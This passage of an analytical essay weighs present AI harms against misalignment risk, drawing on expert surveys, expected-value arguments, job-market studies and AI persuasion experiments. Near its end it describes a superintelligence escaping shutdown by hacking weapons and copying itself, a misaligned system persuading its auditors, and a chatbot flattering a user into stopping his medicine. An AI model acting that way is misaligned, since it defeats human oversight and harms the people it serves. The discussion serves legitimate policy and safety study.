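Michael and colleagues also looked for sets of answers that varied together. The most prominent set combined belief that language models can understand language with a lack of concern about the carbon footprint of large models, so doubters tended to worry more about at least one present harm. Another set combined fear of catastrophe with the opinion that much of the field's research was dubious. In a third, researchers who considered general intelligence an important concern also worried about misuse and carbon emissions. None of these sets explained more than 12% of the variation in answers, and Michael and colleagues warn against sorting individuals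 into camps.

The survey is a limited test of the deflationary argument. Respondents judged whether a model *could* understand, not whether existing ones did, and the question about catastrophe did not mention misalignment. Opinions may also have changed a lot since 2022.

In his 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he emailed, Field asked a more relevant question, about goals instead of understanding. People who expected future AI systems to be "tools without their own goals or drives" did tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn a misbehaving system off. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool, and contrasts it with a view of AI as an uncontrollable agent.

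The pattern makes sense if loss of control depends more on goal-directed behaviour than on understanding. One respondent wrote that current language models have "a broad understanding" but no intrinsic motivations or objectives.

In the sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them thought the risks were generally overstated but still wanted technical researchers to be concerned about them.

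Field found that experts who knew less about AI safety research were less worried, and suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who already fear a catastrophe have more reason to read about it. About 9% of his respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship that funded the survey. The safety researchers' answers differed sharply from everyone else's, which may have made the two camps look more distinct than they are in the wider field.

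Neither survey asked people to weigh present harms against extreme ones. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. They asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, from bias to the collapse of civilisation. Both groups rated existential risks as less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging if they happened. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that governments should balance their efforts across all the risks instead of putting the nearer ones first. Their data are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it, because respondents never had to choose between nearer and existential risks, and only 1.5% of the 8,000 experts invited took part.

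## Whether the priority follows from the premise

The second step goes from the claim that misalignment risk is negligible to the conclusion that present harms should come first. The first step does not establish that claim, since a system without a mind can still be dangerous. A critic might instead support it with evidence about how agents behave. Whether the conclusion would then follow depends on premises that critics seldom state.

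### The argument with its missing premises

Here is the whole argument, with the unstated premises in italics:

1. Today's language models lack understanding, beliefs and goals.
2. *AI systems that lack these cannot cause a catastrophe through misalignment.*
3. *The systems that succeed today's models will have the same limits.*
4. So the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment is negligible.
5. *AI has no other route to catastrophe.*
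6. So the risk of any catastrophe from AI is negligible.
7. Present harms are certain, because they are already happening.
8. *The more probable harm should always come first.*
9. *Work on present harms and work on catastrophe compete, so one has to come first.*
10. So present harms should come first.

Russell, Carlsmith and Shanahan all give reasons to reject premise 2. The other unstated premises would cause trouble even if it were true.

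Premise 3 matters because most warnings about extinction concern future systems, and a limitation in current systems is only weak evidence that later ones will share it. A critic could defend the premise by explaining why no later training method could supply what is missing. Bender and Koller offered such an explanation for systems trained only on text, but they allowed that other training signals might supply it, and developers now use such signals.

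Several critics of extinction warnings reject premise 5. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues accept that AI could accidentally help to kill millions of people, for instance by malfunctioning in an automated nuclear launch system. They think flawed, unintelligent software is more likely to do this than a superintelligence. *Nature*'s editors warn that an arms race in AI-powered weapons is making a catastrophic war more likely, in a passage reproduced in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Misuse is another route to catastrophe, and it doesn't require a system that understands its subject or wants anything. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers used an AI system built to design medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

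A critic needs premise 5 to argue that legislators should stop discussing extinction altogether, but not to argue that present harms outrank *misalignment*.

Premise 8 is necessary only if "negligible" means "small". If the risk were exactly zero, present harms would outrank it on any method of weighing. If the risk is merely small, the ranking depends on a rule that ignores how bad each outcome would be, and few people follow such a rule. For example, a family would be unwise to save for a new washing machine before buying a smoke alarm, even though their current machine is far more likely to break down than their house is to burn.

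Premise 9 is partly a factual claim about attention and money, but it also depends on who is choosing. A parliament can pass laws on both problems, even if a doctoral student has to choose one for a thesis. Organisations can also specialise in one problem without ranking it above the other. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, explains in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it works on present and near-future problems. It takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making artificial general intelligence the sole focus.

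### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A civil servant is 90% sure that the deflationary view is correct and that it rules out catastrophic misalignment. If she is wrong, she thinks the chance of such a catastrophe is 5%. Her overall estimate is therefore

0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%,

or 1 in 200. If she accepts that a mindless system might still cause a catastrophe, and puts that chance at 1%, the total rises to 1.4%.

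The 5% is not outlandish. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports 1,321 AI researchers' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, but the researchers disagreed widely, with the middle 90% of estimates running from 0 to 70%. The question covered every way AI might cause such an outcome, not only misalignment.

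Suppose the civil servant has a fixed sum to spend either on misalignment research or on protecting people from faulty automated decisions, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits. The table gives two sets of values that differ only in how much of the catastrophic risk the money would remove.

| | Misalignment comes first | Present harms come first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.5% | 0.5% |
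| Deaths if it happens | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Share of the risk the money removes | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| **Expected deaths prevented** | **400** | **40** |
| People the money protects from a present harm | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| How bad that harm is, compared with a death | 1/100 | 1/100 |
| **Equivalent in deaths prevented** | **200** | **200** |

She is 90% sure of the deflationary view in both columns, but the order reverses because the problem is ten times harder to reduce in the second. Her certainty also affects the order, since the two options in the first column would tie if she were 95% sure.

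Severity also matters. If losing benefits were a twentieth as bad as dying, because some families lost their homes, the present-harms programme would be worth as much as preventing 1,000 deaths and would have the higher value in both columns. Neglect matters because extra money usually does more good on problems that have received little attention. This could favour either programme. If the government already paid for ten laboratories to study misalignment and nobody checked the benefits software, extra money would probably do more good if spent on checking the software.

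The certainty of present victims also makes the results of helping them easier to check. An auditor could later count how many of the 20,000 people kept their benefits, but nobody could tell whether the research had removed one part in 100,000 of the risk, removed one part in a million, or made things worse. A tenfold error in that estimate is enough to reverse the ranking. Someone who dislikes relying on such estimates therefore has a reason to choose the present-harms programme even when the two totals are equal.

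### How improbable a catastrophe has to be

The philosopher Huw Price and Connelly gave a rule in their reply to the *Nature* editorial that the worse a danger is, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) turns the rule into a slogan, which he hopes will become as familiar as "correlation is not causation", and adds an argument about who bears the burden of proof.

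The argument starts from the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison of courts and emergency rooms. A prosecutor has to prove guilt because convicting an innocent person is the mistake a court most needs to avoid, even if some guilty people go free. Emergency doctors accept the opposite kind of mistake when they give heart tests to healthy people. In both places, the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse. With AI, dismissing a real danger might lead to eight billion deaths, while investigating an imaginary one would waste time and money. Price concludes that the burden falls on those who want to dismiss the danger, including experts, who should allow for the chance that they are wrong.

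The civil servant's 0.5% is 50,000 times Price and Connelly's aviation-based limit of 1 in 10 million. To get below that limit, she would have to be more than 99.9998% sure of the deflationary view. Even very sceptical experts do not obviously meet it. According to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI*, Yann LeCun puts the chance of a catastrophe well below 1% and thinks it is less likely than an asteroid strike. A chance of one in a million would fit that description but would be ten times the limit.

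The aviation figure is also hard to apply to AI, because it is a rate per flight and it is unclear what would count as one flight. Price estimates about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year. If a flight corresponded to the release of a new model, a thousand releases at the permitted risk would add up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, which seems much too high by Price's own reasoning. If it corresponded to the whole history of the technology, the limit would be far stricter. The comparison shows that 0.5% is too high to ignore, but not exactly how low the risk would have to be to ignore it safely.

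Price says he is not taking a side on whether AI threatens humanity. He objects that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the threat with the certainty required. But the two reasons in the passage from AI Now Institute concern the effects of talking about doomsday, not its probability. The editors argue that such talk fuels competition between nations, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also argue that it lets executives and technologists dominate the debate. Talk of a real danger could have both effects. Price is right that these reasons do not justify calling the warnings "fearmongering", but his rule does not rebut them, since scientists could investigate a danger thoroughly without making it the main subject of public debate.

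### Small chances and vast stakes

Price considers the objection that a rule like his would forbid almost anything. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a story by Nick Bostrom. In the story, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises to return tomorrow with a fabulous reward if his victim hands over his wallet now. The victim thinks the chance of this is tiny, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until its value multiplied by that chance exceeds the value of the wallet. Price calls the objection reasonable in general but irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities experts give for disaster are far from tiny.

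Those probabilities may be unreliable. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on Philip Tetlock's forecasting research to argue that experts tend to overestimate dangers from their own field, and that forecasts quickly lose accuracy the further ahead they look. This is a good reason to lower the estimates, but probably not by enough to bring them below Price's limit. Kauk notes that the estimates of practised forecasters and subject experts differ by roughly a factor of ten. Dividing the civil servant's 0.5% by ten leaves 1 in 2,000, which is still 5,000 times the limit.

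Price's answer works less well for the choice between programmes. The chance of a catastrophe in the example is 1 in 200, but the chance that her money prevents one is only 1 in 20 million, even in the column that favours misalignment research. That does look like a tiny probability of an enormous benefit. She could reply that the same is true of many sensible precautions when each contribution is considered separately. A single vote almost never decides an election, but a country where everyone stayed at home for that reason would be badly governed. The worry is therefore a stronger objection to a small donor's calculation than to a society's decision to study the problem at all.

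Torres's complaint that vast stakes make present suffering look trivial also appears in BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024). Present suffering looks most trivial when the calculation of what is at stake includes people who might live in the distant future. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that this part of the calculation is usually wrong, even if one accepts the ethics behind it.

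In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts with a simple model. Let *v* be the value of one century of human life, and let *r* be the chance of extinction in each century, which stays the same for ever. The expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20%, this comes to only four centuries' worth of human life. If *r* is 0.1%, it comes to nearly a thousand.

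Suppose something reduces this century's risk, *r*, by a fraction *f*. It raises the chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*. If a century of human life is worth *v*, surviving is worth *v*/*r*, which counts this century and everything that might follow. Multiplying the two cancels *r*, so the reduction is worth *fv*. Halving the danger is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the danger was 20% or 2%. Eliminating it is worth one century, which is a lot but not astronomical. In Thorstad's model, greater danger does not make reducing it more valuable, because a species that survives one very dangerous century faces another. People who think humanity is in grave danger tend to assume the opposite.

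The main exception is what Thorstad calls the *time of perils* hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth about a tenth of a century. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so soon, because new technology could raise it. But he sets aside the suggestion that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing every other threat. This is a large omission in a dispute about AI, because if the suggestion is right, building such a system safely would bring the enormous benefit that his other cases rule out.

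Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows how much other dangers can change an estimate of cost-effectiveness. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. Their most favourable model gave a cost of 12.5 cents to $5 per year of life saved. When Thorstad assumed that humanity also faced other dangers, for a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to $50 to $200. When he also assumed that the money would reduce the risk only in the present century, it rose to $250 to $1,000. He puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100.

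*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead as saying it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. This resembles the reasoning in the worked example. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk will stay high, but gives a 10% chance to the more hopeful case worth 16 centuries, gets most of the expected value from the 10%. With larger imaginary populations, a one-in-a-billion chance could dominate in the same way, which is the problem of Pascal's mugging again. Philosophers don't agree on where to stop this reasoning, though some would ignore probabilities below a certain level.

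None of this affects the civil servant's calculation much, because it counts only people alive today and a 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe is too high for any sensible cut-off to exclude. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) reports Thorstad's view that reducing bias, privacy violations and labour market disruption may matter more than reducing speculative existential risks, but that people cannot entirely dismiss existential threats. If he is right, the two kinds of work have to be compared on the quantities in the table, without counting trillions of possible descendants.

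### Whether people could stop a catastrophe in time

One can also defend putting present harms first by accepting that AI could be very dangerous but arguing that nobody needs to work on takeover scenarios in particular. Swoboda and colleagues examine two such arguments, reconstructed mostly from newspaper articles and interviews. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. That is a reason to check their reasoning with some care, which readers can do without relying on his word.

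The *argument from human frailty* is that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings. Developers may be careless, users may trust a system too much, and regulators may serve their own interests. One commentator blames many of the risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Society already has good reasons to reduce such failings, and doing so would also reduce the existential risk. There is therefore little need, the argument goes, to spend much on AI takeover scenarios.

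Swoboda and colleagues agree that correcting familiar failings would prevent many serious harms, but doubt that it would be enough. Researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still produce a dangerous combination of discoveries. A defender could call their failure to coordinate another human frailty, but if every technological accident counts as frailty, "reduce frailty" means little more than "prevent accidents", and someone still has to find out which failings matter most. That may require studying the extreme scenarios. For example, a hospital that wants to prevent fatal medication errors has to learn which errors kill people, as well as tell nurses to be careful.

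This reply seems right. The argument is a good reason to expect the two kinds of work to overlap, but it does little to justify abandoning one of them. It also doesn't support the deflationary view, because human failings could be just as disastrous with a machine that understood everything.

The *checkpoints argument* is that humanity would have many chances to stop a superintelligence before it could cause the most harm. Steven Pinker's version is "don't build one". Richards and his colleagues point out that such a system would at first depend on people for electricity, computer chips and data centres. It would need people until the whole economy was automated, and they could change course long before then. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. He has since called AI an existential risk, mainly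 because of misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail because a superintelligence could hack into weapons systems, earn money on financial markets and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. But they define a superintelligence as something that greatly outperforms people in almost every field, including persuasion and planning, so its ability to defeat human precautions comes largely from the definition. Less capable systems might still be dangerous, but off switches and restricted access could work well against them. So if the period before superintelligence is long, the checkpoints argument has more force during that period than they acknowledge.

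They think the decision whether to build such a system is a more promising checkpoint, but doubt that people would recognise the danger in time or agree to stop. New abilities have sometimes appeared in AI models without warning, and developers understand little of how the models work. No leading laboratory joined the pause requested in the 2023 letter. That refusal is evidence about commercial pressure, but a single refusal is weak evidence about how companies would respond to a danger their own tests had revealed.

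Pinker and Schmidt may be right that people could prevent the catastrophe, but their argument has a more basic weakness as a reason for ignoring misalignment, because it depends on the work on misalignment that it is supposed to make unnecessary. If humanity's safety depends on noticing a dangerous system before it gains access to weapons or power stations, somebody has to develop the tests and decide in advance what result would justify stopping.

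### Duties that do not depend on the odds

The strongest grounds for putting present harms first are the claims of the people being harmed, which do not depend on a comparison of expected benefits. Most people think a lifeguard should swim out to a drowning child even if she could save more lives on average by spending the time repairing warning signs. The child has a claim on her that future swimmers do not. Similarly, Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a false face-recognition match, had a claim on the police whether or not their money could do more good elsewhere.

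This reasoning has limits. If a mining company spent everything on rescuing trapped miners and nothing on supporting its tunnels, more miners would die. Extinction is also an unusual case, because its victims would include everyone alive at the time. If it happened this year, we could already identify them, though it is uncertain whether it will happen at all.

Justice concerns who suffers as well as how much. If face-recognition software makes most of its mistakes with people whom the police already treat badly, a simple count of arrests understates the harm. Many critics of AI companies argue from this kind of unfairness. But creating a risk of catastrophe may be unjust too, since a few companies would expose eight billion people to it without their consent.

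People have a more demanding responsibility for harm they are causing. In their Oxford Internet Institute article, Mittelstadt and Wachter cite an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling. If a company's data centre leaves a neighbouring farmer without enough water, the company owes him a remedy. It cannot meet that obligation by paying for safety research instead, even if the research would do more good. Thorstad lists the related view that duties to repair wrongs take precedence over duties to people in the far future, but his own argument does not depend on it.

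People are also responsible for the risks they create. Price, quoting Douglas, notes that reckless driving is an offence even when the driver hits nobody. A company that trains a system it cannot reliably control may be wronging people before any harm occurs, so its duty to the farmer does not excuse it from its duty to everyone else.

These duties give different institutions different priorities. A company whose hiring software unfairly rejects disabled applicants should fix it before giving money to any other cause. A charitable foundation that has harmed nobody has no such duty and may reasonably compare what its money would achieve in each cause. A government has to compensate people its own systems have hurt and also protect the public from dangers that private companies create.

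The second step is therefore invalid. A risk can be large enough to come first even for someone who is 90% sure it does not exist, depending on what people can do about it and what else needs doing. Critics can still defend the conclusion for particular people and institutions by showing that work on present harms would achieve more or that someone has a duty to do it. Neither defence requires showing that language models understand nothing.

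## Whether present harms depend on capable systems

According to its cover text, Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* exposes "bogus claims" about AI and the "real harm" it does to jobs, health and society. This combination can seem inconsistent, because critics say that AI systems can't do much when the subject is extinction, but describe them as powerful enough to change society when the subject is jobs, propaganda or surveillance. It would be odd, for example, to fear losing a job to a language model if it is a Magic 8 Ball, as Hanna and Bender wrote.

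Some critics also worry that their own side underestimates AI. The blog post *The average AI criticism has gotten lazy, and that's dangerous* quotes a warning that people who dismiss AI as useless may let OpenAI become more dominant than Microsoft or Standard Oil ever were.

The charge assumes that a technology has to work before it can do harm, which is often untrue.

### Four classes of harm

Harms from *production* happen while a company builds or runs a system, so they can occur even if the system works badly. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender list artists and authors whose work companies took without paying, and contractors who label disturbing material so that a chatbot won't repeat it. Data centres' use of electricity and water is also a production harm.

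Harms from *failure* happen when a system gets something wrong and someone relies on it. For example, police arrest the wrong man, or a lawyer cites a court case that a chatbot invented.

Some harms come from people's *beliefs* about what a system can do. If a manager replaces staff with a tool in the mistaken belief that it can do their work, the staff still lose their jobs.

Only harms from *success* require real capability. They happen when a system does what its user wants and other people suffer as a result. Examples are mass persuasion, surveillance, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, which Gebru has emphasised more in 2026.

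One product can do harm in several of these ways. A government can use working face-recognition software to track its opponents, and the same software may send an innocent person to jail when it misidentifies someone. A critic can object to both harms without being inconsistent.

"AI" also covers many technologies. The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point* quotes a comparison from Narayanan and Kapoor, who imagine a world where people have only the word "vehicle" and so confuse bikes with spacecraft when they argue about safety or cost. So a critic can say without contradiction that image generators make convincing fake pornography and that language models can't reason.

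### Products that don't work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that scholars and policymakers tend to assume AI products work. Raji and colleagues called this the functionality assumption. People who debate whether a hiring program is fair, for example, may never ask whether it picks good employees.

Raji and colleagues started with a database of more than 800 incidents and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a product described as AI or data-driven had caused harm by failing. They sorted the failures into four groups:

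- *Impossible tasks*, such as judging from a photograph whether someone is a criminal.
- *Engineering failures*, such as Idaho's formula for disability assistance. Its makers had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of errors, and built the formula on the rest.
- *Failures after deployment*, such as the Las Vegas police using unsuitable photographs in almost half of a year's face-recognition searches.
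- *Communication failures*, such as a start-up that sold automated accounting while, according to former employees, human accountants did most of the work.

Some of these failures hurt thousands of people. Michigan's MIDAS program falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in foreign students' English exams. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas, although it lacked the expertise to check the results.

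Raji and colleagues selected failures, so their cases can't show how often AI products fail. Few of the cases involve language models. In one that does, a Google search for what to do when someone has a seizure returned a list of things not to do. Still, the cases show that a critic can document serious harm without believing that a system is any good. Poor performance also simplifies the argument, because a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

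Raji and colleagues also called fears of losing control of a highly intelligent system "extremely premature". They reasoned that people who fear AI will work too well must assume that it works at all, and that developers can get it to carry out any objective they clearly state. A system that can do nothing can't escape control, but misalignment doesn't require developers to be able to instil any objective they like. The researchers who trained an agent to collect a coin had a clear objective, yet the agent learned to go to the coin's usual place instead. This was a failure of functionality, even though the agent was competent at getting there.

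### Criticism that feeds on hype

Raji and colleagues took the term *criti-hype* from Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. The term means criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims about its product and then warns about the consequences. Vinsel gives the example of disinformation researchers who repeat the industry's claim that recommendation algorithms can control what people buy and how they vote.

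Critics of extinction warnings find the idea useful. Vice, for example, invited Vinsel onto a podcast that applied it to fears of AI firing the world's nuclear weapons. But the idea applies equally to any harm that depends on a system working well, including harms that the same critics call real. Raji and colleagues can't be accused of applying the idea selectively, because they accepted that language models might help spread propaganda but said that people who worried about this were neglecting the models' practical limitations.

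Vinsel complained in 2024, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, that academics who publicly deplore technological harm often choose to study fashionable new technologies that few people use yet. This is a sensible reason to study benefit systems and hiring software, but a weaker reason to ignore a new technology, because hype and early warnings can be hard to tell apart until someone runs tests.

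### What an employer has to believe

The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow has made the best-known argument that overestimating AI causes harm. In *AI can't do your job* (2025), a post on his blog Pluralistic, he wrote that an AI salesman can convince a boss to replace a worker with a chatbot that can't do the worker's job. His example was Elon Musk persuading the US government to replace federal employees.

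In a Jacobin interview, *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026), Doctorow treats the question of whether AI can do someone's job as unproductive. He thinks it matters much more whom a machine serves and whom it is used against. According to his Guardian essay, *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage* (2026), AI companies promise investors that when a boss replaces a worker with AI, the boss will keep half of the worker's salary and the AI company will get the other half. He told Salon that the investment bubble built on this promise had doubled in a year to $1.4 trillion. Companies that need to justify so much money have a strong reason to make the promise whether or not it is true.

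Some employers have little reason to hire people back when the work goes undone, because they never cared much about it. Pluralistic (2026) gives call centres as an example: companies first moved the work to staff who had no authority to solve customers' problems, then replaced them with chatbots that couldn't solve the problems either.

Hanna and Bender describe employers who dismiss people and then rehire them at lower pay to correct a machine's output. Fear of this practice was one of the motives for the Hollywood writers' strike. The practice requires some capability in the system as well as employers' belief in it, because a machine's draft saves money only if correcting it costs less than writing a new one.

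Doctorow explains how people could lose their jobs to a poor system, but he doesn't show how many jobs have been lost or whether the systems involved were poor.

### Jobs for young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for the effect in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could plausibly automate, then divided them into five groups.

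The study found no evidence of widespread job losses. Employment in its sample grew by about 6% from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the most exposed group.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the other three, a gap that had been 15% in July 2025. The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

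Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. They tested several other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table shows how far, in percentage points, employment growth for young people in the most exposed group lagged behind growth for those in the least exposed group.

| Adjusted for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
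|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, but adjusting for them changes little. Adjusting for education cuts the gap by about half or more, and the remaining gap is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Something other than AI may have hurt the market for young graduates. Alternatively, AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment hides part of AI's effect.

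Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work explains the fall in juniors' share of new hires better than AI does. They studied résumé data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. High exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in juniors' share by 2025 when considered separately. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that companies find beginners harder to supervise and train remotely.

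The timing gives them some support. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, also points to remote work in a 2026 working paper and finds no consistent negative effect in occupations exposed to AI.

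But Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work using data that Lambert and Schindler gave them, and most of the gap remained. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young employees up to June 2026, while Lambert and Schindler measured juniors' share of hiring up to 2025. AI may also have begun to have an effect later than remote work did, and Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects on employment. The gap for young workers is well documented in the ADP data and smaller in national surveys, but how much of it AI caused is still uncertain.

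Payroll records also look the same whether an employer stops recruiting junior programmers because an AI system writes good code or merely because the employer believed a sales pitch. Two findings hint that the systems' actual abilities explain part of the fall in employment. In a separate analysis based on conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over to Claude, but not in the same way where they mostly used it for help with their own work. The gap has also kept widening, whereas one might expect disappointed employers to have resumed hiring by now. Neither finding rules out Doctorow's explanation.

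So a critic can say that some young people are losing their jobs because of AI without accepting that AI can do those jobs. A forecast of mass, lasting unemployment does depend on AI being able to do the work, because most employers would eventually notice if the work weren't getting done.

### Persuading strangers

Persuasion is easier to test, because researchers can measure directly whether a system succeeds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something neutral.

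Members of the public recruited as persuaders moved opinion 4.7 points more than the neutral chat did, and AI systems moved it 8.2 points more than those recruits did. The researchers then tested 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI systems still beat them by 4.6 points. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but they were still 4.1 points behind.

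In the last experiment, professional fundraisers and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p and Claude raised it by about 21p.

The AI systems' main advantage was the volume of text they produced. They replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to the debaters' speed and length, the systems lost their lead over the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants largely could not tell true claims from false ones. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), one earlier set of large experiments similarly found that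 factual detail mattered more than tailoring messages to the individual or using a bigger model, though studies of tailoring have had conflicting results.

*Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* recounts how Doctorow has mocked the idea that Meta has a "mind-control ray" for making people buy things, and nothing in these experiments resembles one. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers, whereas a real campaign would struggle to get 14 minutes of a stranger's attention.

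The experiments therefore show an ability, but they don't measure how much harm it is doing. The claim that AI propaganda is already changing elections needs further evidence that campaigns have reached enough voters and changed enough votes.

The results also don't show that the systems understood their arguments or wanted to win. In the policy conversations, the debaters had picked the positions and the researchers told the systems to persuade by providing information. Skill at a task doesn't imply understanding or desire, as chess programs show. But the systems matched the coached debaters even when limited to human speed and length, so speed was not their only strength. That result is hard to explain if they were haphazardly stitching phrases together.

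### Where the charge holds

The charge fails for harms from production, because a company that takes an author's books without paying has wronged the author even if the resulting model is worthless. It also fails for harms from failure, because the critic is complaining about the system's weakness. For harms from belief, it fails as long as the critic claims only that employers and officials act on what they have heard about the systems. It begins to apply when the critic predicts losses so large and lasting that they could happen only if the systems were able to do the work.

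Some harms occur because a system does its task well, and whether a critic can consistently warn of them depends on what the critic has denied about language models. Someone can consistently say that the models don't grasp meaning and have no beliefs or wishes, but persuade people very effectively. A critic who denies that they have much ability contradicts that denial by warning that they will out-argue human campaigners.

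Hanna and Bender's article mostly avoids this inconsistency. Surveillance and deepfakes, which they list among the real harms, mainly involve software other than language models. They describe machine-written text as pollution that readers mistake for reliable information, and text only has to be fluent for readers to make that mistake. But their Magic 8 Ball comparison and their denial that the models can reason would be hard to reconcile with a warning about skilled persuasion. Critics can drop such claims and still oppose the present harms. The technology writer Molly White admitted that, after some early tests, she had been quick to dismiss language models as more or less useless before she had learned how to prompt them.

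However, a critic who accepts that some harms come from systems that work well can no longer dismiss misalignment on the grounds that the systems are too weak to do anything. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a misaligned system could use persuasion on its auditors. Loss of control would also require a tendency to resist oversight and enough access to do so. Doctorow's argument about belief suggests one way a system might get that access, since a manager who overestimates it enough to replace staff with it may also give it the staff's passwords.

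## Chatbot failures as misalignment that already harms people

Misalignment already harms people if, for example, a chatbot keeps agreeing with a frightened user until he stops taking his medicine. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) warned of this kind of failure more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

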